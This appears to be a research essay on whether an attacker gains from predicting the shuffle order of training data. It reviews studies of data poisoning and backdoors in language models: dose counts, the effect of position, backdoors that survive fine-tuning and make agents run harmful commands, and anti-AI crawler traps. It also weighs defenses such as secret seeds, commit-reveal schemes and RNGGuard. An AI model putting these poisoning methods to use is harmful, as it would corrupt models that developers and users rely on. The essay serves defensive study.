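In a local test, Carlini and colleagues swapped 1,000 poisoned images into that dataset for each target picture, and the trained model misclassified 60% of the targets as intended. Each epoch had about 130,000 batches, so with a random shuffle, all but a handful of the 1,000 images for a given target would have been in a batch with none of the others, yet the attack still worked on most targets.

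These lists are public and numbered, but an attacker can't tell from them which slot an image will occupy. Conceptual Captions 3M, an older dataset, listed 3.3 million images, but only 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Standard download tools skip missing images, so people who download the same list at different times can get datasets of different lengths.

Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes that let users detect changed images, and the most popular download tool can check them. Many users may not want to use this check, because harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash. Only 1.1 million of the Conceptual Captions images still matched their hashes.

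Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, stopped making mid-month snapshots in January and released a new export alongside the old one (Wikimedia, 2026). Scheduled jobs create the new export from stored tables (Wikimedia, *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, 2025). The table that holds the current text of every page takes in changes once a day (Wikimedia, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025).

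For users of the new export, the time that matters is probably the table's last update before the export. The weakness remains, because outsiders can still predict a monthly date. The engineers wanted simpler and more reliable software, and neither a random order nor a review period appears in their records of the change. In early 2026, they had no plans to retire the older job that exports article text.

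Poison has also turned up in real crawls, although Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used split-view poisoning on the two datasets they checked. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced tools that opponents of AI run to trap crawlers in endless generated pages or feed them text and code with deliberate errors. They found 564 documents from three sites running such tools in Common Crawl, and one page in FineWeb, a published training dataset. These counts don't show what share of such pages survives into FineWeb, because FineWeb can't include pages crawled after its release.

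The people who run these tools can leave the pages up and wait for a crawler, so they don't need to predict its schedule. Filters may do little to stop them. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, 93.6% of the faulty code from one tool passed a public set of filters, compared with 95.0% of real code.

### What each party knows and can do

| Party | What they know | What they can do | Would predicting the order help? |
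|---|---|---|---|
| Web author | Perhaps the seed and code, but not the final dataset | Write pages and comments | Hardly |
| Contributor to a small public dataset | Often the number of rows, their own row and the training script | Propose new or changed rows | Possibly, if nothing changes before training |
| Participant in federated or open distributed training | Their own data and perhaps the shared order | Choose their own data or return false results | Seldom |
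| Insider | The final data and the order | Rearrange, replace or skip examples | They don't need to |

Graf and colleagues assume a web author who has no access to the training system and can't control which pages end up in the dataset. They call this attacker's influence "indirect and probabilistic". Open datasets make the attacker's work somewhat easier because their developers publish the sources and filters, but Graf and colleagues don't establish how much easier.

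A contributor to a small public dataset comes closest to meeting the first three conditions in the first section. Suppose a project fine-tunes a model on a public file of 5,000 questions and answers, using a public script with a fixed seed. A contributor can find the positions of their own rows in the file and use them to predict which batches those rows will land in. But one later contribution or deleted duplicate can make the prediction wrong, and the maintainers can realistically read all 5,000 rows.

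Outside contractors also write fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors. They add that researchers have studied whether this is feasible less than they have studied whether poisoning web data is. A contractor who sees only their own work wouldn't know how many rows the final dataset has or where their own rows fall in it.

In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send updates to a server. They can usually choose the order of their own examples, so an attacker who participates doesn't need to predict it. The server normally chooses who takes part in each round. Knowing that schedule could help an attacker, but the seed for a participant's local shuffle doesn't reveal it.

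In open distributed training, volunteers share the work of training one model. If a public seed determines who gets which batch, a participant may be able to work out which batches they will get and when. They could also return a false result without poisoning any examples, which is why the scheme by Zhao and colleagues has a verifier repeat some of the work.

An insider can choose the order directly, as in the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues. The supply-chain attacks that Prabhu and colleagues describe could also target the operating system call that supplies random seeds. A developer could then follow every recommendation about fresh seeds and still get a seed the attacker knows. An attacker who can do this has already broken into part of the system and may be able to do more than predict the shuffle.

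### How much a known order could save

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents, scattered at random, were enough to backdoor language models of several sizes. An attacker might want the documents in a particular part of training, such as the end. The next section covers whether that would help, but simple probability limits how much knowing the order could reduce the number of poisoned documents needed.

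If $N$ poisoned documents fall at random in a single pass through the data, and the attacker cares about a fraction $f$ of the run, then

$$\text{expected number there} = Nf, \qquad \text{chance of none} \approx (1-f)^N$$

An attacker who plants 250 documents without knowing the order can expect 2.5 of them to land in the last 1% of training, with about an 8% chance that none do. To expect 250 there, the attacker would need to plant 25,000. The table applies the same calculation to other parts of a run. Its last row uses a run of 143,000 batches, as in Pythia.

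| Part of the run | Expected number out of 250 | Chance of none | Total needed to expect 250 there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10% | 25 | Less than 1 in 100 billion | 2,500 |
| Last 1% | 2.5 | 8% | 25,000 |
| Last 0.1% | 0.25 | 78% | 250,000 |
| One chosen batch | 0.002 | 99.8% | 36 million |

Perfect knowledge of the order could therefore cut the amount of poison needed to target the last 1% of training by at most a factor of 100, and only if the attack needs 250 documents there.

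Knowing the order also doesn't let the attacker change it. The shuffle spreads the available slots across the whole run, so an attacker who can't choose their slots needs access to about 25,000 to have 250 in the last 1% of the run, even if they know the seed. Knowing the seed would let them poison only those 250, which might make the attack harder to notice.

Most of the saving disappears if the attacker is unsure of the dataset's size. Suppose they have narrowed it down to 1,000 equally likely values and choose their slots on the basis of one of them. If they are right, all 250 documents land in the last 1%. If they are wrong, and the shuffle is of the kind in which one extra example changes everything, only about 2.5 do. The average is

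$$0.001 \times 250 + 0.999 \times 2.5 \approx 2.75$$

compared with 2.5 for an attacker who knows nothing about the order.

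## Does the position of poisoned examples matter?

Knowing the shuffle order helps an attacker only if poisoned examples do more harm at some positions in the training order than at others. For backdoors in language models, the best evidence is that attackers don't need to choose positions, because a few hundred documents scattered at random by the developer's own shuffle are enough. Position still has some effect, mostly on how much of the poison the finished model retains.

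### Scattered poison is enough

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and trained a model for every combination with each of three seeds.

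The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The team measured the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted the attack as successful if the rise was more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after a similar number of poisoned documents. So the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text.

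Fine-tuning gave nearly the same result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, on datasets of different sizes, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. They then searched for a formula that would fit the attack success rate (ASR), given $n$ training examples of which $\beta$ were poisoned:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers mean little. But a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changes the number of poisoned examples needed. This weakens one of the main reasons to bunch poison together, which is to protect it from dilution.

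These runs show that random placement works, but not whether another arrangement would work better. A shuffle spreads 250 documents fairly evenly whatever the seed, so the runs all tested much the same arrangement. Other pretraining experiments have the same limitation. For example, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also reports on models trained with poison at random positions.

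### Packing poison into one batch

Tests on Pythia suggest that an attacker who knows the batches would be making a mistake by putting many poisoned examples into the same one to dominate an update.

Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and inserted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given share of poison per batch, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples regardless of how the poisoned batches were spaced. When that share was higher, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same success rate.

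The team guesses that a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data for the poisoning to work. Ten poisoned examples in one batch contribute to a single update, while the same ten spread across ten batches contribute to ten updates, each starting from where the last one left the model.

Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so even the 10% setting put about 100 poisoned examples in a batch. Souly and colleagues saw the penalty only at high densities, which they don't expect a realistic attack to reach. A random shuffle certainly wouldn't reach them. If it scatters 250 poisoned examples over Pythia's 143,000 batches, there is about an 80% chance that no two share a batch. The 250 examples then affect 250 separate updates, which is the most an attacker could get even by knowing the seed.

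### Early or late

To test whether the stage of training matters, the team took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training and trained each on up to ten fully poisoned batches. Four were enough for a high attack success rate at all three checkpoints. The team used the same learning rate for all three to isolate the effect of the clean data the model had already seen. With Pythia's original learning rates, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned batches, though the results at 35,000 were noisier.

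This measures how quickly a model learns a backdoor, but an attacker also needs the backdoor to last. After five poisoned batches at 142,000, the success rate fell slowly over the rest of the run, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. Backdoors planted at the halfway point also faded slowly over at least 1,700 clean batches, at different rates depending on how the poison was mixed in. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three such cases, Souly and colleagues don't claim to know what makes a backdoor last.

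Those tests covered about 1,700 batches, roughly 1% of Pythia's training, while a backdoor planted at batch 35,000 would have to survive 108,000 more. Logarithmic decay is slow enough that some of the backdoor's effect might last that long, but the tests are too short to show whether it would.

Early poison does give the attacker one advantage because it is harder to notice. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes also switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training corrected this quickly, while the backdoor faded more slowly.

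Souly and colleagues tested position more directly in their fine-tuning experiments, where they mixed the poisoned examples evenly through the data, put them all at the start, or put them all at the end.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | Works best | Works best |
| All at the end | About as good with 100 or more poisoned examples | Ineffective |
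| All at the start | Mostly ineffective once clean data follow | Mostly ineffective |

In the right-hand column, poisoned examples placed late in training fail because the learning rate is close to zero by the time the model reaches them. When they come early, later training on clean data removes their effect. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

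With very little poison, however, early placement worked better. Twenty poisoned examples could install the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, even with a constant learning rate. This surprised the team, who reason that the clean fine-tuning must have made the backdoor harder to learn without completely removing one already there. In support of this, installing the backdoor late took fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000. They have no good explanation and call for more research.

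The Pythia tests showed no such resistance, but they may have used too many poisoned examples to detect it, since four fully poisoned batches contain about 4,000. The 20-example result is therefore the clearest sign that position can determine whether a small attack succeeds. It is of little help to someone who knows the seed, though, because an even spread worked best overall and an ordinary shuffle provides one. A shuffle has about a one-in-a-million chance of putting all 20 examples in the second half of the data.

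### Recency and the learning rate

The main argument that position matters is that models tend to remember recent text better than older text, an effect used in the palimpsest test for stolen models. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) observed this effect in a model of 1.5 billion parameters, on which they ran ten experiments during a single training run. In one, they added faint noise to some of the training data and later tested the model for traces of it. The later the noise appeared in training, the easier it was to detect. They call this "recency bias" and consider it important for understanding security weaknesses.

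The model became much better at predicting a batch's text right after training on it, then lost much of that gain. Repetition helped the model remember. At the end of training, its score was about one percentage point too high on test questions whose answers had appeared four times in the training data, and 19 points too high on those whose answers had appeared 144 times.

One of the ten experiments was a poisoning attack, with the poisoned examples spread evenly over the training run. The attack worked despite the forgetting, and the trigger made the model reveal much more of its prompts. As with the larger doses of test answers, the poison recurred throughout training, so the model had always seen some of it recently.

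If the learning rate stays constant, a text's influence probably depends on how long ago the model saw it, not on how far training had progressed by then. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes tests on a small model of 100 million parameters, in which memorisation of individual tokens didn't seem to depend on how capable the model had become. But most developers lower the learning rate during training, so the last examples don't always have the most influence.

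Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, went back over the training batches in order and computed the finished model's loss on each one. A low loss means the model has retained the batch well. Across 600 training runs, with models of up to 3.9 billion parameters, they could predict the shape of the resulting loss curve from the optimiser's settings.

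Their prediction starts from the fact that AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. This is called weight decay, and it makes old updates fade. With $T$ updates in total, a learning rate of $\eta_i$ at update $i$ and a weight decay of $\lambda$, the share of update $i$ in the final weights is

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

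The first part is the size of the update when it happened, and the product is what remains of it after all the later shrinking. Suppose the learning rate is constant for the first 70% of the run and then drops to a hundredth of its value. Suppose also that before the drop, an update fades to about a third of its size over a tenth of the run. Compared with the last update, one just before the drop then counts about 97 times as much, and one from the middle of the run counts 13 times as much.

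The formula alone overestimates the effect of early updates, because the model keeps changing and an old update may no longer suit it. Bergsma and colleagues add a second term to account for this. With that term, the correlation between the predicted and measured curves was about 0.98.

They argue that this explains why finishing training on a set of school mathematics problems helped Meta's 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but not the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model's final phase lasted only about three updates, with a learning rate that was already tiny and fell to zero, so the model would have retained almost nothing from the problems.

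The same team also trained ten models of 610 million parameters, giving each the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. Placing the text where the curve was lowest gave the best results on code, better than spreading it evenly. This is the best evidence that someone who can place data gains something over a random shuffle.

I would be wrong to carry it straight over to poison, though.

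The code-heavy text made up 10% of the training data, compared with less than 0.001% for the 250 poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. It also resembled the rest of the data, whereas backdoor examples teach the model to respond to something it otherwise never sees.

That difference may affect how fast poison fades. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate how the final model would change if one example $z$ were missing from the batch at step $t$. For plain gradient descent, the change in the loss on a test example $v$ is roughly

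$$\eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, v)^{\top} \left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

The term on the right is the change that the example made to the model's weights. Each later batch multiplies that change by $I - \eta_k H_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ contains the second derivatives of the batch's loss. This mostly shrinks the parts of the change that later examples also affect. An early text about quantum computing therefore loses more influence if many similar texts follow than if few do. Clean data contain no examples of the trigger, which may be why clean pretraining weakened the Pythia backdoor so slowly.

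When Wang and colleagues applied the method to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, influence was very high briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. They divided each score by the learning rate at that step. Learning rates usually start close to zero, so the scores overstate the actual influence of the first batches. The method also treats the optimiser as plain gradient descent, which is only an approximation for models like Pythia.

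In all these results, the favourable regions are broad stretches of the run rather than particular batches. An attacker has even less to gain from choosing the position when a model trains for many epochs, because every poisoned example comes up again in the last epoch.

### Whether poison survives later training

A language model goes through several more stages of training after pretraining. A backdoor is of little use to an attacker if those stages remove it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

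When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 examples in which the model answered in English even when the question was in German, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that they had backdoored through fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but didn't fully remove it. But these examples trained directly against the unwanted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it so precisely.

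In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed poisoned pretraining with clean training that was not aimed at the backdoor. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The later stages were supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The backdoor made the agent issue a harmful command.

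The backdoor survived all three stages. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was one that occurs naturally in users' requests, and on 10.5% when the trigger was rare. With the natural trigger, it issued the command in about half of all single attempts. Larger models were more vulnerable. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the average success rate rose from 30% straight after pretraining to 92% once fine-tuning had taught the model the format of its task, so a test at the end of pretraining would have understated the danger.

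The attackers in this study know nothing about the training order, and their poisoned documents end up at random positions. The poison can therefore survive later training without a favourable position, at least when there is a lot of it (about 500,000 documents here). When the team used only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run.

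Results also varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the final success rate ranged from 24% to 84% across three seeds. Data order might explain some of that range, but a training seed normally sets the starting weights too, so these runs don't isolate the effect of data order.

Hu and colleagues also point out that many developers now add a phase of higher-quality data after main pretraining, and that nobody knows how this affects whether the effects of poisoning persist. The developer chooses which sources go into this later phase, and the seed determines only where a document falls within its phase.

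### Poison that lowers accuracy

An attacker may want to make a model worse rather than plant a backdoor. *Let the Neurons Die* lets us compare the effects of order and content in the same small network, which learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images. Putting 100 selected images at the start of the training sequence lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%.

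That is 89 more mistakes on 10,000 test images, in a single run with one seed. Moving 50 images did less damage than moving 20, and some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. The attack also required the ability to set the order. Shumailov and colleagues showed in experiments that insiders with control over whole epochs can do far more damage.

Adding 200 synthetic images and letting the learner shuffle them did much more harm. In most conditions, accuracy after five epochs was about 86% to 88%, but some models recovered within that time, including those that received 2,000 synthetic images spread over all ten digits. The content of the poison clearly mattered more than its amount, and the poison didn't have to be in a particular position to do harm.

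Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, reached a similar result on CIFAR-10 with a much stronger attack. They altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%), and accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier method, under the same limits, had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. While developing the poison, they repeatedly trained models from fresh starting weights on newly shuffled data, so its effect didn't depend on one particular order. The poison also worked against a more standard training method that they hadn't used to develop it, lowering accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

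### Attacks too small to work at random

Knowing the order could help most with an attack that is slightly too small to succeed without it. In the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked. Perhaps 100 would also work in the right places, but none of the experiments described here tested this, and their results point to different places. Recency effects suggest putting the poison late in the run, though not at the very end if the learning rate has dropped. The fine-tuning result with 20 examples suggests putting it at the start, and the tests of batch density suggest spreading it out.

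Suppose 100 poisoned documents would be enough if they all fell in the last tenth of training. Even with the seed, an attacker would need about 1,000 slots to have 100 there, and anyone with 1,000 slots could poison 250 at random and succeed without knowing the order. So the seed wouldn't make the attack possible for anyone who couldn't already carry it out.

Using fewer poisoned documents would again make the attack harder to detect. If a reviewer reads a random 1% of the dataset and recognises any poisoned document on sight, 250 poisoned documents have about an 8% chance of all escaping notice, and 100 have about a 37% chance. This advantage would depend on an effect of position that nobody has yet demonstrated at this scale, and on the attacker predicting the final order exactly.

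## What would close the channel, and at what cost

There is little evidence that an outsider gains anything by aiming poison at a chosen batch, but developers needn't wait for better evidence if prevention is easy. The attack requires all four conditions set out in the first section, so hiding the data order removes the first and is enough to prevent it.

The table compares four ways to close the channel. None of them stops an attacker who scatters a few hundred poisoned documents through the data without needing them to land in particular batches, or an insider who arranges the batches directly.

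| Remedy | What it takes from the attacker | Who else can get around it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret random seed | The order (condition 1) | Anyone who can read the project's settings | Outsiders can't repeat the run |
| Secure generator for the shuffle | One route to the order, state recovery | Anyone who has the seed | Poor support in PyTorch |
| Seed drawn after the dataset is final | The order, for as long as they can add data | Anyone who can change the data later | The dataset must really be final |
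| Seed committed before training and published afterwards | The order, until the run is over | Anyone who can read the settings during the run | Outsiders have to wait |

### A secret seed

Drawing a fresh seed from the operating system takes no noticeable time, and the developer can still repeat the run if they log the seed. How long the seed needs to be depends on what an attacker can observe. Before training starts, the attacker can't check whether a guess is right, so they have one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing a 32-bit seed. But if part of the order leaks, a search at the speed of the image-seed attack would cover all 32-bit seeds in 140 minutes.

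The same search through 128-bit seeds would take about $2 \times 10^{25}$ years. PyTorch's CPU generator uses only 32 bits of its seed, so a developer who wants the protection of a 128-bit seed has to compute the order with another generator and pass the result to the data loader.

A secret seed also has to stay out of public scripts, logs and checkpoints. It is hardest to keep from someone inside the project who can both read the settings and contribute data, such as a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples. A seed drawn from the operating system's source of random numbers isn't secret if an attacker has corrupted that source. Prabhu and colleagues recommend protecting software against this kind of tampering with existing tools such as Sigstore.

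### A secure generator

A cryptographically secure generator prevents an attacker from working out the generator's state from its outputs and using it to predict the shuffle. No one is known to have used this attack against a training run. The protection would matter most in a program that uses one generator for several jobs and reveals some of the numbers, for instance as noise in published images. Giving the shuffle its own generator and secret seed would also solve that problem.

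Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect any secure generator.

The usual objection to secure generators is that they are slow, which is a serious problem for privacy noise but much less of one for shuffling. A model with a million weights needs a million noise values at every update, or 5 billion in an ImageNet epoch of 5,000 updates. Shuffling ImageNet takes about 1.28 million random draws per epoch, roughly 4,000 times fewer. Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, uses an insecure generator by default because of the overhead, and its developers recommend switching to the secure one for the final run.

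The bigger obstacle is outdated software. For secure random numbers, Opacus uses torchcsprng, which Prabhu and colleagues describe as the only secure generator PyTorch supports. It takes its seed from the operating system and generates numbers with the AES cipher, on a CPU or GPU. According to their paper, it hasn't been updated since 2021 and takes extra effort to use with newer versions of PyTorch and Opacus. They had to build it from source for their experiments.

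A developer who only wants a secure shuffle doesn't need torchcsprng, because a data order is a list of whole numbers that any program can produce. They could draw the order directly from the operating system's random number generator and save the list instead of a seed. At four bytes per position, the list takes about 5 megabytes for each epoch of ImageNet.

### Drawing the seed after the data are final

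A poisoner has to place an example before the dataset is final. If the developer generates the seed only after that, nobody can have used it to plan the poisoning, including the contractor who can read every settings file. The developer could even publish the seed immediately. The schemes by Zhao, Choi and their colleagues rely on the same timing.

The developer should not add or remove any documents after drawing the seed. Suppose a developer draws the seed, removes 40 documents after a legal complaint, and accepts 40 replacements. Anyone who knew the seed could have placed a replacement in a batch of their choice, so the developer should draw a new seed before training. A hash of the whole dataset, recorded before the draw, would show whether anything had changed.

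Some models never have a final dataset because they keep training on new material, but their developers can still close the data in blocks. A company that trains on each day's messages overnight could close the list at midnight and draw a seed a minute later. The sender of a message would know which night the model would train on it, but not in which batch. This wouldn't stop Wisdom and colleagues' attacks on continual learning, which need no seed.

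Developers also have to override any constant default seed. Freezing the data before shuffling doesn't close the channel if the shuffle uses DistributedSampler's default seed of 0, because an attacker can know that seed in advance.

### Committing first and publishing later

A developer can keep the seed secret during the run and still make the run reproducible afterward. They publish a hash of the seed before training, which commits them to it, and reveal the seed when training ends.

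A short seed needs extra care here. If the developer hashes a 32-bit seed by itself, anyone can hash all 4.3 billion candidates and see which one matches. At ten million hashes a second, that takes about seven minutes. The published hash would then supply the one thing an outsider lacked before training, a way to check guesses. The standard solution is to hash the seed $s$ together with a long random number $r$:

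$$c = H(s, r)$$

If $r$ has 256 bits, nobody can search for it. A run could then go as follows:

1. The developer freezes the dataset and publishes its hash.
2. The developer draws $s$ and $r$ from the operating system, keeps both private, and publishes $c$.
3. The model trains, and the software logs every restart and skipped batch.
4. The developer publishes $s$ and $r$. Anyone can hash them, compare the result with $c$, and, if they have the code and the data, recompute the order.

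During training, outsiders have only $c$, from which they can learn nothing useful about the order. Afterwards they can study the model as researchers studied Pythia, and they know that the developer didn't pick a convenient seed after seeing the results. Because the data is frozen before the seed is drawn, a leak during the run wouldn't help a poisoner.

A dishonest developer could still commit to 20 seeds, train a model with each, and reveal only the seed of the model they preferred. Requiring developers to reveal the seed behind every commitment would expose this, provided they couldn't publish commitments under another name.

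The log in step 3 can also help against an insider. If it contains a hash of each batch as it reaches the model, the developer can compare these hashes with those of the batches the seed should have produced. A storage operator who rearranges examples, as in the attacks by Shumailov and colleagues, would cause a mismatch. An insider who can also edit the log would avoid detection.

### RNGGuard

Prabhu and colleagues doubt that developers can count on fixes to each framework, because maintainers may not have time to make them promptly and a separate secure copy of a framework would need its own maintenance. Their tool, RNGGuard, instead changes how PyTorch behaves while a program is running, without editing PyTorch's source code.

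The researchers first listed seven basic PyTorch functions that produce random numbers, including `randperm`, which shuffles a list of positions. They then used CodeQL, a tool for searching source code, to trace every higher-level function that relies on those seven. To use RNGGuard, a developer imports it at the top of a training script, before PyTorch. Python allows a program to replace functions in a loaded library, so later calls go to RNGGuard's versions.

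In static mode, RNGGuard supplies a generator seeded by the operating system whenever a call doesn't specify one. For differential privacy, it substitutes a cryptographically secure generator. In dynamic mode, it also collects the numbers in samples of 100 and tests whether each sample follows the expected distribution. It warns when chance alone would produce such a poor fit less than 1% of the time. About one healthy sample in 100 will therefore set off a false alarm, so a long run will produce many of them.

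The team timed one epoch of training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode (47% longer) and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. For differentially private training, static mode increased training time by 16.5% and dynamic mode by 650%. In later tests of ways to speed up the dynamic checks, private training took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 seconds when training paused for every check. Running the checks alongside training and testing only every tenth sequence reduced the 571 seconds to 108.

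Protecting the shuffle accounts for almost none of the 7 extra seconds, because a training run shuffles only once per epoch. Shuffling 1,000 positions took 0.010 milliseconds normally and 0.017 milliseconds in static mode. The increase came mainly from RNGGuard having to create a new generator.

As Prabhu and colleagues describe it, however, static mode may not change the data order in ordinary training. It adds a generator only when a call lacks one, and both of PyTorch's samplers create their own and pass it to the shuffling function. DistributedSampler would therefore keep its public default seed. RNGGuard can also check whether a call uses a safely seeded generator, which might catch this, but the team reports no test on a sampler with a constant seed. They tested an attack that used tampered starting weights, which RNGGuard detected and corrected.

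Replacing DistributedSampler's seed automatically would be risky anyway, because all the processes that share the work need the same one.

Dynamic mode can't solve the problem either, since a generator with a public seed produces numbers that look normal. The team found a similar weakness in DeltaSiege, a tool for finding violations of differential privacy. With protection against rounding attacks switched on, DeltaSiege reported violations in 36 of 60 runs with a secure generator and 32 of 60 with an insecure one. Reading the code that sets the seed is a better check than testing the numbers.

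### Where hidden batches already matter

For differentially private training, secrecy about the batches is already part of the standard theory. The usual method, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length and adds random noise to the batch's total. The guarantee compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. For any set of possible results $S$, a training method $A$ must satisfy

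$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the results barely depend on whether the record was in the data. The term $\delta$ allows for a small chance of failure.

Random sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee. If each update uses a random fraction $q$ of the data, its $\varepsilon$ falls to roughly $q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$. For example, an update with $\varepsilon = 1$ has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.017 when it uses a random 1% of the data. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide to private training, attributes this "privacy amplification" to the uncertainty over whether an example contributed at all.

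Someone who knows the batches doesn't have that uncertainty. *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018), a study of a tool for sharing research data, calls the condition "secrecy of the sample" and warns against relying on it if membership can leak. Hiding the sample can require reading much more data. *Oblivious Sampling Algorithms for Private Data Analysis* (2020) deals with secure hardware that reads data from ordinary memory, where an observer can watch which records it fetches. Reading the entire dataset for every batch would hide the sample, but if a batch is 0.01% of the data, that means reading 10,000 times as much as necessary. The paper proposes more efficient algorithms whose memory accesses don't depend on the sample.

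A secret shuffle isn't enough for the standard privacy guarantee, because the theory mostly assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example has an independent chance of joining each batch. *SoK* (2026), a review of joint training on encrypted data, notes that one such system doesn't qualify for privacy amplification even though it hides its shuffle from the servers that perform it.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared Poisson sampling, a fixed known order and a secret shuffle over one epoch of 10,000 batches in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*. At a low noise level, $\varepsilon$ was below 1.96 with Poisson sampling, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 7. With the fixed order, $\varepsilon$ was about 10.997, which allows a factor of about 60,000. The secret shuffle was hardly better, with $\varepsilon$ of at least 10.994. With more noise,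 the bounds were 0.031 for Poisson sampling and 0.26 for shuffling.

The analysis assumes an adversary who sees the noisy total from every batch, which is far more than a training run normally reveals. Because shuffled batches have a fixed size, the totals from batches without a particular record can still help the adversary locate that record. Under Poisson sampling, knowing where the other records are doesn't help locate it.

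Actual training runs can also leak more than claimed. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested how well an adversary could tell whether one chosen record was in the data. With a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1.0, the measured value was at least 3.46 for batches of 100, but only 0.96 for batches of 1,000. The largest gaps appeared with small batches and powerful adversaries. Imperfect shuffles did worse. With a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the measured value was 0.29 for a partial shuffle and 1.00 when the batches were made first and their order was then shuffled.

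Even the size of a batch can leak information. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, point out that Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, and the usual privacy guarantee assumes that nobody sees those sizes. In federated training, the server can count the messages it receives. Capping the batch size doubles the noise that training needs, because when one person leaves a full batch, someone else takes their place, and the total can shift by two gradients instead of one.

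One remedy is to add a random number of blank entries to each batch. With the best distribution tested for that number, the privacy loss from revealing the padded sizes was below 1% once the average number of blanks matched the standard deviation of the batch size. For batches that average 1,000 examples, that would be about 32 blanks.

Less random sampling can sometimes give more privacy. In *Less Random, More Private*, Dong and Özgür (2026) studied a scheme that uses every example in the same number of randomly chosen updates. It needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling, which by chance uses some examples much more often than others and so exposes them more. The privacy guarantee still assumes that the adversary doesn't know which updates used each example.

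This precedent shows that developers can have a sound reason to hide batches, but that reason is privacy rather than poisoning. A poisoner needs the batch order before the data are final, while a privacy attacker can use it years later. Publishing the seed after training is therefore a good policy for an ordinary run but a bad one for a differentially private run that relies on amplification. Publication would remove the uncertainty about whose data were in each batch, and if the same seed generated the noise, anyone could subtract the noise too.

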